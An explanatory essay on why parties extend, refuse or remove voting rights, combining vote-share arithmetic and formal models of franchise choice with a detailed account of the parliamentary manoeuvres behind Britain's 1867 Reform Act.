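# Partisan electoral calculation as a driver of suffrage reform

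## Why people who have the vote extend it to others

The franchise, or suffrage, is the legal right to vote. In 1800, in countries that held elections, it belonged mostly to men who owned property. A century later most Western countries let all adult men vote, and women gained the vote soon after. Revolutions brought about some of these changes, but in many other cases legislators elected by a small electorate passed laws that enlarged it.

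Partisan electoral calculation is one explanation of why people who have the vote extend it to others. A party estimates how a change in who may vote will affect its hold on office or its power to enact its policies, and supports or resists the change accordingly.

Legislators who widen the franchise reduce the power of the people who elected them, so it is puzzling that they do it voluntarily. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, show that voluntary extension fits the usual models of politics badly. If elections decide how to divide a fixed sum of public money, each new voter is another claimant. If they decide a single question such as the tax rate, a wider franchise generally moves the decision away from what most of the old voters want. McConnaughy (2013), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, adds that a party with a larger electorate has more people to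 persuade and bring to the polls at every election. Changing the law is also hard. In an American state it usually takes a constitutional amendment, which can require a two-thirds majority in both chambers, passage in successive sessions, and then a referendum among the voters whose influence the amendment would reduce.

### Medians and seats

An imaginary country has three districts, each of which elects one member to the assembly. The first district has five voters, whose preferred income tax rates are 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10 per cent. The voter who wants 6 per cent is the median voter, because as many voters want a lower rate as want a higher one. If everyone prefers whichever of two rates is closer to their own, the rate closer to the median voter's always wins, so a candidate who wants the seat has good reason to promise 6 per cent.

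If two poorer residents, who want 20 and 22, also get the vote, the median of the seven voters is the one who wants 9. The tax goes up by half, and three of the five original voters are worse off. Lizzeri and Persico note that whenever newcomers change who the median voter is, more than half of the old electorate should oppose letting them in. But in this example the other two original voters gain, because the one who wanted 9 gets exactly that and the one who wanted 10 gets a tax much closer to it.

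How many seats a party loses when its opponents gain voters depends on where those voters live. Suppose a country has three districts with five voters each. A Low Tax party has three supporters in each of the first two districts and one in the third, and a High Tax party has the rest. Low Tax therefore wins two of the three seats with seven of the fifteen votes. Then six more people gain the vote, and all of them support High Tax. If all six live in the third district, Low Tax keeps both its seats. If two live in each district, Low Tax loses both seats by four votes to three.

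A party has to consider where new voters will live as well as how they will vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, report that Britain's Reform Act of 1867 raised the number of voters by 145 per cent in the boroughs (towns with their own members of parliament) but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. McConnaughy makes the related point that a party with a rural base might have little objection to giving the vote to immigrants who all live in the cities, since few of its own legislators would be accountable to them.

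### What a party can hope to gain

Writers on suffrage reform often conflate several motives that require different evidence. The simplest is the wish to win the next election. Janda, in *Issue Orientation*, a guide to classifying parties by their positions, expects any party that foresees a net gain in votes to promote an extension avidly. Political scientists call it strategic enfranchisement when a party promotes an extension to gain or keep power through the new voters. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds this kind of electoral logic in the 44 per cent of cases where women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. In these cases, politicians who faced competition supported reform when they believed that women would, on average, support their party. A party may also extend the franchise because some of its existing supporters demand it and could vote for another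 party, which McConnaughy thinks has been much more common in the United States.

Another motive for extending the vote is to change policy. A politician with this motive could lose office and still consider the reform a success. In the first district of the example, the voter who wants a tax of 9 per cent may not care which party holds the seat as long as the rate goes up. Llavador and Oxoby (2004) argue in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* that an elite with conflicting economic interests uses the suffrage to influence what the government does. People whose money is in sectors that gain from lower tariffs, or from public spending on schools and health, have a reason to enfranchise voters who want the same things. The political scientist V. O. Key, whom McConnaughy quotes, thought that under competition "some of those within the privileged circle will hope for allies" from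 outside it.

The remaining motive is parliamentary advantage, which is what a party gains inside the legislature by passing a reform, whoever the new voters later support. The party may stay in office, split its opponents, or control what the bill says. Acemoglu and Robinson briefly describe a Swedish example. The first Liberal government fell in 1906 after it failed to pass universal male suffrage, and Lindman's Conservative government passed its own version in 1907. The new law gave all men the vote for one house of parliament, but for the other it kept a taxpayer qualification and a system that gave some people several votes. Lindman had reason to do this even if he expected no new voters to choose his party, because the Liberals would otherwise have settled the question on terms worse for the Conservatives.

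The difference between these motives matters when weighing evidence against the view that party competition drives reform. British Conservatives carried the Reform Act of 1867 from a minority position in the House of Commons, then lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the defeat as evidence, though not proof, against the view that party competition drove the reform. At most, it is evidence that the hope of winning votes was not the motive. They also cite the historian Maurice Cowling, who argued that Conservatives backed the bill because the Liberals might otherwise carry reform on their own lines. A party with that worry had already achieved its aim when the bill passed, before the election.

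### Refusing the vote and taking it away

Electoral calculation can also lead a party to leave the franchise alone. McConnaughy expects this of any dominant party, since it is already winning and new voters could only put that at risk. Refusals are harder to study than reforms because they leave less evidence. Janda writes that parties that fear a loss skirt the issue in public and try to smother it in private.

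Between 1859 and 1865, the Liberal prime minister Palmerston and the Conservative leader Lord Derby colluded to keep the suffrage from coming up in parliament. Acemoglu and Robinson take this as a reason to doubt that parties would extend the vote simply to stay in power. This seems weak evidence, because two leaders who each saw more risk than gain in reform would have done the same.

Politicians sometimes refuse to extend the vote by leaving existing laws in place as circumstances change. Many American states bar people with felony convictions from voting, and these laws exclude far more people now than they once did because imprisonment has grown. Valelly (2016), in *How Suffrage Politics Made—and Makes—America*, calls this "political drift" and observes that state politicians are generally reluctant to bring former prisoners into the electorate.

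Parties also take the vote away. McConnaughy counts three of thirteen US state constitutions that barred people of colour from voting in 1790, and twenty of twenty-six by 1840. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about America in the 1830s, nevertheless thought that each concession would lead to another until everyone could vote. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions in 1850 removed 2.8 million men from the rolls.

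These numbers alone do not prove a party motive. The motive is much plainer in the American South. Between about 1889 and 1910, Southern Democrats drove black men, who had been the rival Republicans' main supporters, out of the electorate almost completely. Valelly calls this strategic disenfranchisement and treats it as the counterpart of strategic enfranchisement. The historian Keyssar finds that efforts to restrict American voting have tended to follow expansions. That is also when a party hurt by an expansion would most want to undo it.

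### The rival explanations

The threat explanation holds that elites extend the vote to avert revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor have little reason to trust a promise of money once the danger has passed, whereas the vote lets them keep claiming it. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) find evidence consistent with this explanation in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Earl Grey, introducing reform in Britain in 1831, told parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

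Lizzeri and Persico argue that members of the elite who get no personal favours from politicians may want a larger electorate because it would lead to more spending on public goods. Politicians can win a small electorate with favours, but they can win a larger one only with things like sewers and clean water. Others hold that people changed their minds about who deserves a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this explanation for British women but reject it for British workers.

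Pressure from organised movements is another reason. DuBois, in *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, objects to casual talk of governments "granting" women the vote, since in the great majority of cases a women's movement had demanded it first. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, by contrast, thought that the newly enfranchised had done about as much to widen the suffrage as shoppers do to widen the market for toothpaste. Valelly, who otherwise builds on Schattschneider, thinks this goes too far, because movements set the parties' agendas, lobbied officials and helped to mobilise voters.

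The best explanation may also differ from one group to another. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, concludes from statistics on most of the world that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it, and that the parties that then organised them treated women's suffrage as a tool of electoral competition.

These explanations are all compatible with partisan calculation. Even Acemoglu and Robinson, who put the threat of revolution first, say that both British parties of the 1860s thought reform was inevitable and saw that its details could help or hurt them. On that account, outside pressure explains why reform happened, and partisan calculation explains whose bill passed and whom it enfranchised. Much of the disagreement comes from treating why reform happened and what form it took as one question.

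### What would show calculation at work

Someone can always claim afterwards that a party's decision to extend, refuse or remove the vote suited the party, so the explanation is only useful if there is evidence from before the decision. The best evidence is a recorded forecast, in which politicians estimate how the new voters will vote. For American cases, Valelly suggests looking in legislative debates, roll calls, newspapers and archived letters, but warns that these contain a mixture of forecasts, deep uncertainty and sincere views about political rights. A private letter that counts the likely votes in each county is good evidence of calculation, but a speech about justice is poor evidence either way, because a politician who expected to gain votes would also have had reason to give it.

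A party's election results after a reform do not show what it expected beforehand, since it may have expected gratitude from new voters and not received it, or gained by luck. Przeworski makes a similar point about spending. Other researchers have found that welfare budgets rose in the United States and Switzerland after women got the vote, but he argues that this does not mean the men who supported votes for women wanted larger budgets.

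If partisan calculation drove a reform, its sponsors should have expected to gain and its opponents to lose. The keenest sponsors should also have been in some electoral danger, since McConnaughy argues that enfranchising new voters is worthwhile only for politicians threatened with defeat. Her account of legislatures suggests caution about roll calls, however, because a legislator can introduce a suffrage bill, help it out of committee and vote for it while feeling sure that it will never become law. If the bill has to go to a referendum, party leaders who want it to fail can choose an election with low turnout, word the question confusingly, or put it on the same ballot as a prohibition measure that will bring out hostile voters. A vote in favour is therefore stronger evidence of support when the bill had a real chance of becoming law.

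The wording of a suffrage law can also be evidence of partisan calculation. Southern US states introduced literacy tests for voters and then, in grandfather clauses, excused men whose immediate ancestors had been entitled to vote. A legislator worried only about illiterate voters would have had no use for the exemption. In Britain in 1867, the Conservative leader Disraeli kept down the number of seats moved from the counties to the boroughs, which limited the damage new borough voters could do to his party. Odd provisions can also result from compromise, so a close fit with one party's interest is more convincing when there is also an electoral forecast from the time.

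Evidence against electoral calculation as the motive would be a party pressing for a reform that its own managers expected would lose it seats, or a safe majority extending the vote when nobody demanded it. Motives are harder to identify when conviction and advantage favor the same policy. According to Valelly, Republicans who support laws requiring proof of eligibility to vote firmly believe both that electoral fraud is real and that it benefits Democrats. Democrats call the same laws vote suppression. Letters and roll calls are unlikely to separate the Republicans' principles from their expectation of electoral advantage.

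## When enfranchising a group pays: arithmetic and formal models

Suppose a party has the support of 48 per cent of a country's 1,000,000 voters, and parliament could give the vote to another 400,000 people. There is one rival party, everyone entitled to vote does so, and nobody changes sides. The party's share of the vote rises if more than 48 per cent of the new voters support it, but to win it needs more than 55 per cent of them. It has 480,000 votes and needs just over 700,000 of the new total of 1,400,000, so just over 220,000 must come from the new voters. With 52 per cent of them, its share would rise to about 49 per cent and it would still lose.

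If only 60 per cent of the newcomers vote, they cast 240,000 votes and bring the total to 1,240,000. To reach half, the party needs 140,000 of the newcomers' votes, or 58.3 per cent. It started 40,000 votes behind its rival, and a smaller group has to favour the party by a larger percentage margin to close that gap. The number of votes a party gains on its rival from a group is the group's size, times the proportion who vote, times the party's percentage lead among those voters.

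In general, a party with a share *s* of *N* existing votes wins when its share of *n* new votes is greater than 1/2 + (1/2 − *s*) × *N*/*n*. The party on 48 per cent would need unanimous support from a group of 40,000 just to tie. The leading party, on 52 per cent, can admit the 400,000 and keep its majority as long as more than 45 per cent of them support it.

A party that is behind can increase its vote share by enfranchising people who mostly oppose it. If it starts on 40 per cent and 45 per cent of the newcomers back it, its share rises to 41.4 per cent, even though its deficit grows from 200,000 votes to 240,000. Under proportional representation, where seats follow each party's share of the vote, it would win a larger share of the seats. In a presidential election it would still lose.

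Grimmer and Hersh (2024), in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, use similar arithmetic to explain why recent, bitterly contested American voting laws have had almost no effect on election results. They imagine a state with a million eligible voters that has just split 51 to 49 for the Democrats. A Republican legislature then adds a voting requirement that affects 4 per cent of the electorate, 60 per cent of them Democrats, and lowers turnout in that group by three percentage points. The law stops 720 Democrats and 480 Republicans from voting. This net gain of 240 votes still leaves Republicans losing the next election by nearly 20,000.

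One of the real cases Grimmer and Hersh examine is an Arizona rule under which officials rejected the whole ballot of anyone who voted in the wrong precinct. A lawyer for the Republican National Committee defended the rule because changing it would put Republicans at a disadvantage. Grimmer and Hersh estimate that the rule gave Republicans an advantage of 177 votes, while the state's margin in the 2016 presidential election was more than 90,000. Parties evidently can calculate the effect of a voting rule, and go to court over it, even when very few votes are at stake.

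Grimmer and Hersh think the laws that could change results are those that target a large group of politically similar people and strongly affect whether they vote. A suffrage act that gives a whole class the vote can do both. The group's turnout starts from zero, and in the example above, the newcomers are more than a quarter of the enlarged electorate.

National totals can mislead a party whose seats depend on separate districts. Like the Low Tax party in the earlier example, it loses no seats to hostile new voters if they all live in districts it already loses, and it gains none from friendly new voters if they all live in districts it already wins. A party that can also draw the boundaries or set the number of seats per district has more ways to make a wider franchise safe for itself.

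### A landed party and a capitalist party

The party in these examples wants to win, whereas the parties in Llavador and Oxoby's 2005 model want a particular economic policy. New voters matter to them because they change the policies that any government will adopt.

In the model, landlords own the farms, capitalists own the factories, and workers can work for either. Farms pay every worker the same wage. Factories pay according to skill, so the more skilled workers go into industry and earn more than farm workers. The government can tax incomes and spend the money on things that make industry more productive, such as infrastructure and schools.

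Landlords want none of this policy, since they would pay the tax and get nothing for it. Capitalists want some, because it raises their profits. The richest among them want the least, because the policy adds the same amount to every capitalist's profits but the tax takes more from the rich. Industrial workers want more of the policy than the median capitalist does. Farm workers benefit only indirectly, when others leave for the factories and farm wages rise, and this may not be enough to make the tax worthwhile.

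In the model, landlords and capitalists always have the vote. Workers have it if their income reaches a threshold, which the party in office sets before each election. An agrarian party representing the landlords competes with a liberal party representing the capitalists. Both know exactly what everyone wants, so both promise the policy that the median voter prefers, and each wins half the time. Holding office therefore matters only because it lets a party decide who will vote at the next election, and so who the median voter will be.

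Lowering the threshold enfranchises workers from the top down, so every industrial worker gets the vote before any farm worker does.

Suppose 15 per cent of a country's people are landlords, 20 per cent capitalists, 25 per cent industrial workers and 40 per cent farm workers. Suppose also that landlords and farm workers want no tax, and that every capitalist wants a lower tax than industrial workers do. If only the elite of landlords and capitalists votes, there will be some tax, because capitalists outnumber landlords by 20 to 15. The tax will be low, because the median voter is a capitalist richer than seven-eighths of the other capitalists.

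A capitalist party in office wants the median capitalist to be the median voter. It can achieve this by enfranchising industrial workers equal to 15 per cent of the population, whose votes offset the landlords'. If it enfranchised all the industrial workers, who are 25 per cent of the population, a poorer capitalist would become the median voter and the tax would be higher than the party wants, so it enfranchises only some of them.

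A partial extension of the vote is worse for a landed party in office than no extension, because each industrial worker who gets the vote pushes the tax up. But if the party enfranchises everyone, the farm workers join the landlords to form a 55 per cent majority against any tax. The party therefore gives everyone the vote, even though it wanted the fewest industrial workers in the electorate.

Llavador and Oxoby prove this more generally. In their model, the landed party always chooses either an elite franchise or universal suffrage, while the capitalist party extends the vote only until the median capitalist becomes the median voter. This helps explain why conservatives sometimes enfranchised more people than liberals would have, as Bismarck did in Germany and the Conservatives in Chile.

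If 15 per cent of the population then moves from farms to factories, 40 per cent are in industry and 25 per cent in agriculture. Under universal suffrage, only 40 per cent now oppose the tax, and the median voter is the median capitalist. The landed party would now get a lower tax from the elite franchise, so it reverses its choice and keeps the workers out. The table shows the tax under each franchise before and after the move.

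| Who can vote | 25% industrial, 40% farm workers | 40% industrial, 25% farm workers |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords and capitalists | Low | Low |
| The elite and industrial workers equal to 15% of the population | What the median capitalist wants | What the median capitalist wants |
| The elite and all industrial workers | Higher than the median capitalist wants | What industrial workers want |
| Everyone | None | What the median capitalist wants |

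The landed party's choice changes when the two groups of workers are equal in number, which in this country is 32.5 per cent each. The elite votes in any case, so universal suffrage helps the landlords only if it brings in more farm workers than industrial workers. After the move, the capitalist party is indifferent between universal suffrage and its partial extension, because landlords and farm workers together exactly balance the industrial workers. If slightly more or fewer people had moved, it would again prefer the partial extension.

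Rising wages bring more workers over the threshold even if nobody changes it. Llavador and Oxoby cite Sweden, where the share of men with the vote rose between 1872 and 1908 from 21 to 45 per cent in the towns and from 22 to 33 per cent in the countryside, without any change in the law. A capitalist party could sometimes wait for this to happen, but a landed party that wanted to keep the same electorate would have to raise the threshold.

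Llavador and Oxoby compare the model with eleven countries, mostly between 1850 and the First World War. Some cases fit well. When Swiss Liberals wrote a new constitution in 1848, they gave the vote to about 31 per cent of the population, less than their Conservative opponents had proposed. Danish Liberals had pushed for a wider franchise while out of office, but after gaining power in 1901 they halted further changes that would have enfranchised supporters of the Social Democrats.

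Other cases fit the model only loosely. It implies that a landed party in an industrial country will favour a narrow franchise, yet Llavador and Oxoby, who class Britain as industrial, describe its Conservatives as favouring broader voting rights than the Liberals did. They treat Sweden's Agrarian Party as the equivalent of their capitalist party because of its members' economic interests. That may well be right, but such choices make the model easier to confirm, especially with only eleven countries. Llavador and Oxoby also leave out the United States, where the states made many of the rules, and admit that the model does not explain why some northern European countries had both rapid growth and large extensions of the vote.

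### Relaxing the assumptions

The landed party in the first version of the example can give everyone the vote because it knows what farm workers want, but in practice it would have to guess. If just under one farm worker in five wanted the industrial policy as much as factory workers do, universal suffrage would produce the same low tax as the elite franchise. If more did, the landlords would be worse off than under the elite franchise. Because the elite franchise guarantees them a small tax, a cautious landed party might keep it even when its best guess favoured universal suffrage.

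Turnout matters in a similar way. The model assumes that everyone who can vote does. If everyone else votes but fewer than 75 per cent of the farm workers do, the landlords no longer have a majority against the tax. Below 62.5 per cent, industrial workers outnumber the farm workers who vote, and the landed party would have done better to keep both groups out. Turnout could easily be that low among people who live far from a polling place or have never voted. A party planning to rely on rural voters would need a way to get them to the polls.

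Landlords could often control how their workers voted. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson argue that employers can influence workers' votes by threatening to take away jobs worth keeping. Their main example is Chile, where landlords controlled their workers' votes when there was no secret ballot. A landlord with this power does not need to worry about whether farm workers would gain from an industrial policy. Llavador and Oxoby acknowledge that conservatives in several countries expected peasants to support them out of religion or loyalty to a king, and treat these motives as equivalent to an economic interest. They probably are equivalent for the next election, but a party that relies on votes cast under pressure has to consider what will happen if voting becomes secret.

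A politician who cared only about office would have no reason in this model to prefer one franchise to another, since each party wins half the time under any of them. That result depends on both parties being free to promise whatever the median voter wants. If they had to keep to their own programmes, the landed party would get at least 55 per cent of the vote under universal suffrage in the first version of the example, and it would win office as well as abolish the tax. Real parties fall between these two cases, because they can adjust their promises, but only within limits set by their members and past records.

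Judd, Sasso and Steel (2024), in *Electoral Competition with Targeted Voting Costs*, model elections in which parties can change their platforms and citizens can choose whether to vote. When a law makes voting harder for one group, both parties move their platforms towards everyone else. This gives the targeted group more reason to vote and the others less, so turnout and vote shares may hardly change, even though policy can change a great deal. If this is right, small effects on election results, like those that Grimmer and Hersh find, do not show that a voting law was unimportant.

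The income threshold is another simplification, because parties have used other qualifications to choose their voters more precisely. Llavador and Oxoby mention that Canadian Conservatives required voters to have been born British citizens, which excluded American settlers, and that former Spanish colonies replaced wealth requirements with literacy requirements, which let in *criollo* supporters (people of Spanish descent) and kept out Native Americans. If the landed party in the example could admit farm workers alone, it would need slightly more than 5 per cent of the population to outvote the capitalists. This would give it a reason to make the partial extension that the model rules out.

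A governing party also usually cannot set the rules alone. McConnaughy groups Llavador and Oxoby with those who explain suffrage by divisions within the elite, and objects that such accounts leave out the legislature. A partial extension of the suffrage might therefore be a compromise that neither party would have chosen.

Parties in the model also have no reason to look beyond the next election, because their chance of winning is always one half and whoever wins can change the threshold again. If the vote could not be taken back, the landed party in the example could give everyone the vote while most workers were farm workers, and then be stuck with the electorate in the second column of the table after industry grew.

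The University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power* describes a model of "democracy by deterrence", in which each party refrains from bending electoral rules because its rival could retaliate later. Deterrence breaks down when one party can threaten little retaliation because the law gives its rival much more scope to bend the rules. This can happen when the weaker party's supporters belong to a group that is easier to target.

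All of this assumes that voters disagree only about the amount of industrial policy. If they also disagree about religion, there may be no stable choice of electorate. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) assumes that people judge a possible electorate by the decisions it would make. With two issues, a group can prefer a second electorate to the first and a third to the second, but still prefer the first to the third. The paper shows that such cycles can be of any length. A party's best franchise could then depend on which proposal came up first, and a party that raised a new issue could upset a franchise that had suited it.

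### Resentment

Lawrimore and Denisenko (2026), in *Voter Resentment and the Strategic Dynamics of Enfranchisement*, model how keeping a group from voting can hurt a party beyond the next election. Members of the excluded group may resent the party and punish it if they get the vote anyway. The programme of a July 2026 conference in Fontainebleau lists the paper as unpublished and gives only an abstract, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on particular assumptions.

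Suppose a party has the support of 52 per cent of 1,000,000 voters, and 46 per cent of the 400,000 outsiders would support it if it gave them the vote now. It would still win after enfranchising them, with 50.3 per cent, but refusing would keep its share at 52 per cent for now. If the rival party later passes the reform and resentment has reduced the newcomers' support to 38 per cent, the party will lose with 48 per cent. Whether it should refuse depends on how likely the group is to get the vote eventually and how much the party cares about elections several years away.

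Lawrimore and Denisenko find that when voters are more sensitive to past obstruction, governing parties generally enfranchise them sooner. Parties with a strong base may instead respond by delaying and relying on their core supporters. Suppose the party on 52 per cent has obstructed the group for years, reducing its support among them from 46 to 44 per cent. It needs more than 45 per cent to keep its majority, so a reform that would once have been safe would now lose it the election. Its past obstruction has therefore given it a reason to keep refusing. Suffrage movements that publicise a party's obstruction make further obstruction more damaging to the party, but they could also persuade a strong party that it has nothing to gain from giving in.

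They also find that more precise information about the group's support can encourage strong parties to enfranchise it and discourage weaker ones. One possible reason is that a party that already expects to lose risks little by enfranchising a group whose support is uncertain. The party on 48 per cent needs the support of 55 per cent of the newcomers to win. If it knows that exactly 52 per cent would support it, it knows that it will lose. If their support is equally likely to be 46 or 58 per cent, the average is the same but the party has an even chance of winning. For its rival, on 52 per cent, the same uncertainty turns a certain victory into an even chance of defeat, so a reliable forecast would make enfranchisement safer.

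In this model, unlike in the simple arithmetic, a party's conduct over the bill affects how much support it gets from the newcomers. Grimmer and Hersh doubt that most voting laws have this effect, since it is hard to imagine people changing parties over postal ballot rules. They make an exception for the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which greatly increased turnout among Black Americans and contributed to a major realignment of the parties. Resentment is therefore more plausible after a long, public fight over whether a group may vote at all than after a change in voting procedure.

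## Britain's Reform Act of 1867

In June 1866 the House of Commons brought down a Liberal government over a bill that would have given the vote to about 400,000 more men. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, had warned that the bill would hand the country to "selfish and obscure mediocrities". In July 1867, with no general election in between, the same House passed a bill from a minority Conservative government that went much further.

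The 1867 Act changed voting rules that dated from 1832. In a borough, a man could vote if he occupied a building worth £10 a year and had paid his rates, the local taxes that funded poor relief. In the counties, owners of small freehold properties had an old right to vote, and some of them lived in towns and voted Liberal.

### Disraeli's letter and the bill of 1859

In April 1857 Disraeli wrote to Lord Derby, the Conservative leader, that their party was "now a corpse" and that parliamentary reform might revive it. Most of the letter, which McLean quotes at length in *Successes and Failures of Benjamin Disraeli's Rhetoric and Heresthetics*, is about how parliamentary seats were distributed. Disraeli thought that cliques of Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) ran the small boroughs and held the balance of power. He suggested cutting those boroughs to one member each and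 giving fifty more members to the counties. He also wanted to attach every £10 householder in the counties to a borough constituency.

In a recorded forecast ten years before the Act, Disraeli expected the Conservatives to gain from moving seats and voters around. The counties would have more MPs, and townspeople would no longer dilute the Conservative vote there.

Derby preferred to quietly support Palmerston, the Liberal prime minister, against Lord John Russell, the Liberal who most wanted reform. But when the Conservatives took office in 1858, they drafted a bill along Disraeli's lines. It lowered the county qualification to £10, the same as in the boroughs, which looked generous. It also required men with borough freeholds to vote in the borough instead of the county, and Derby called this the "keystone of the whole". According to McLean, the bill would also have moved fifty-two seats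 from the boroughs to the counties. Disraeli wrote to many of the party's local election agents to ask how a lower qualification would affect Conservative strength.

Russell defeated the bill in March 1859 with a motion that objected to the change in freeholders' votes and demanded a wider suffrage in the towns. Cautious Liberals could support it for the first reason and Radicals for the second. The Conservatives left office, and the Liberals then failed to pass a bill of their own in 1860. Robert Saunders, in *Democracy and the Vote in British Politics, 1848–1867* (2011), thinks this left the Liberals with an awkward record, because they had thrown out a government whose reform did not go far enough and then produced no reform themselves. In 1867 many Liberals were reluctant to do the same again.

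### How the Liberal bill failed

After Palmerston died in October 1865, Russell became prime minister, with William Gladstone as chancellor of the exchequer. In March 1866 Gladstone introduced a bill to lower the borough qualification from a rental value of £10 to £7 and set the county qualification at £14. He explained the arithmetic to the House in such detail that the opposition laughed at him. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, quotes his estimate that the £7 qualification would add a net 156,000 men to the electorate.

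The most damaging opposition to Gladstone's 1866 reform bill came from a group of his fellow Liberals, led by Robert Lowe, who thought enough working men already had the vote. The Radical John Bright nicknamed them the Adullamites, after the biblical cave where the discontented gathered. Disraeli let them propose hostile amendments and then had the Conservatives support them. One amendment, from Earl Grosvenor, would have delayed any change in the franchise until the government had also produced its plan for redistributing seats. It failed by only five votes, with thirty-five Liberals supporting it.

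The government produced the plan anyway, which gave every MP who stood to lose his seat a personal reason to oppose reform. On 18 June the government was defeated by 315 votes to 304 on an amendment to measure the £7 threshold by rateable value instead of rent. Rateable value was lower because assessors made deductions for repairs and insurance, so the change would have excluded about 60,000 of the men Gladstone wanted to admit. Forty-four Liberals voted for the amendment against their own leaders, and the government resigned.

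Derby formed a minority government after the Adullamites refused to join him. His correspondence with Disraeli over the next few months is the best evidence of what the two men wanted. On 29 July Disraeli proposed taking up the Liberal bill where it had stopped, with a £6 rating line in the boroughs, and passing it quickly. He said this would "cut the ground entirely from under Gladstone" and leave the Conservatives' own anti-reformers with nothing to conspire about.

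Derby preferred to start with a set of general resolutions. He hoped that Radicals would have to propose amendments that offended moderate Liberals and "widen the existing breach". In November Disraeli agreed that if the House discussed the resolutions, the Liberal party would probably break up. If Gladstone beat them narrowly instead, they could hold an election on the choice between Bright's policy and their own. The passages that McLean quotes from their letters are about parliamentary advantage, and in them neither man estimates how many people would gain the vote or which party they would support.

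### Household suffrage with safeguards

The resolutions failed, and a bill with a £6 property threshold for voting soon failed too. On 18 March 1867 Disraeli introduced a bill with no such threshold. It would give the vote to any man in a borough who had lived there for two years, occupied a dwelling, and personally paid the rates on it.

There was a conservative argument for dropping the line, since a parliament that chose £7 would have no good answer to a demand for £6 a few years later. Saunders finds that MPs of both parties wanted what they called a resting place, a principle they could defend against further demands. Few opposed all change, but hardly any wanted democracy. Payment of rates looked like a test of character that would last.

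The bill's safeguards were meant to limit the number of poorer voters. The requirement to pay rates personally excluded tenants whose landlords paid for them, and the two-year residence rule excluded people who moved often. Householders who paid at least twenty shillings a year in direct taxes would have a second vote, and special qualifications, known as fancy franchises, would give votes to graduates, members of the learned professions and men with £50 in savings. Disraeli told the House that the rating clause would enfranchise 237,000 men, and that the second votes and special qualifications would add 305,000 to offset them. Carlisle notes that, on those figures, the bill would have admitted only slightly more people than Gladstone's, and fewer workers.

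Disraeli threatened that the government would resign if the House passed any of Gladstone's amendments. Hall, McClelland and Rendall recount in *Defining the Victorian Nation* that the government won the critical vote on 12 April by 310 to 289 because a group of Liberals deserted Gladstone. Some had been Adullamites, and others were Radicals who wanted more reform. James Clay, a Radical MP and old friend of Disraeli, had advised Liberal and Radical members that they would get a better bill from the Conservatives than from Gladstone.

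This was good advice, because a minority government that survived on Radical votes would have to keep making concessions to the Radicals, while Gladstone, with a united Liberal party behind him, would also have had to satisfy Lowe's allies. The government's reliance on Radical votes also helps explain how the House could accept a more extensive reform in 1867 than the one it had rejected in 1866. The Adullamites had won in 1866 only because the whole Conservative party voted with them. Once the Conservatives were sponsoring a reform bill themselves, the few dozen Adullamite Liberals could not stop it.

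At the start of May the House began to remove the safeguards, passing an amendment by the Liberal MP Acton Ayrton that cut the residence requirement from two years to one. McLean says Disraeli agreed to it to please the Radicals, but Cowling, in *The acceptance of Hodgkinson's amendment*, a chapter of his 1967 book on the Act, describes it as a defeat for the government. Some Conservatives voted for the amendment and many others abstained, although the government had made the two-year rule a question of confidence a month earlier. The cabinet then gave way. Cowling thought that if Disraeli kept resisting, losing and conceding, MPs would stop believing he was in control. Disraeli therefore had good reason to accept the next awkward amendment before it came to a vote.

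The second votes disappeared as well. Nobody had reliable lists of the taxpayers who were supposed to have them. Lodgers got the vote if their rooms were worth £10 a year. By mid-May, personal payment of rates was the main protection left.

### Compounding and Hodgkinson's amendment

Most tenants of cheap housing did not pay rates themselves. They paid a single sum to the landlord, who passed the rates on to the parish, usually at a discount. This arrangement, called compounding, gave the collector fewer people to chase and let the tenant pay in small regular amounts. But officials copied the first draft of the voters' list from the list of people who had paid rates directly, so a compounder's name was usually missing. According to Carlisle, 4,921 compounders in the London parish of St Giles occupied property that met the £10 rule in 1865, but only five of them had the vote.

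Under the March bill, a compounder could qualify for the vote by paying the rates himself instead of through his landlord, but this would cost him money. One speaker in Hansard (the published record of debates) gave the example of a house on which the full rate was 20 shillings and the landlord's discounted rate was 15. A tenant who wanted the vote would pay 20 shillings but could deduct only 15 from his rent. Gladstone called the 5-shilling difference a fine. The speaker who gave the example asked why a compounder should pay less than a neighbour who had always paid the full rate in person.

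On 17 May Grosvenor Hodgkinson, a little-known Liberal, proposed to abolish compounding in parliamentary boroughs, so that parishes would have to charge rates to the occupier alone. His amendment kept the rule that a voter must pay his own rates but removed the arrangement that had stopped many people from meeting it. Earlier that month, an MP quoted in Hansard had put the number of compound householders at 476,593 and said he would be glad to see the compounding Acts swept away. Carlisle, drawing on Cowling and Saunders, estimates that Hodgkinson's amendment enfranchised about half a million people.

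Gladstone spoke for the amendment and offered to give up his own demand for a fixed line. Disraeli accepted it that evening in a thinly attended House, without consulting the cabinet, and it passed without a vote. The weekly Spectator reported at the time that Gladstone had treated the change as the condition for ending his active opposition to the bill. Disraeli therefore got a much easier passage. His first draft of the new clauses still allowed compounding where landlord and tenant agreed to it, and Hodgkinson objected to this exception too. The final Act ended compounding.

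Before they reached Hodgkinson's proposal that day, MPs considered another way to exclude the very poor. Hansard records an amendment by a member named Watkin to deny the vote to anyone whose house had fewer than two rooms. Another member wanted the two rooms to contain at least 1,600 cubic feet of air. Watkin feared that rival parties would build hovels to create voters, since a few extra voters could decide the result in a small borough. He quoted a report on Totnes, in Devon, where people had put up sheds in meadows to create £10 voting qualifications, a practice that had helped the Liberals most.

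After accepting Hodgkinson's amendment, Disraeli dropped the fancy franchises. The Commons passed the bill on 15 July without a division. Derby told the House of Lords that he would resign if they rejected the bill, and it became law in August.

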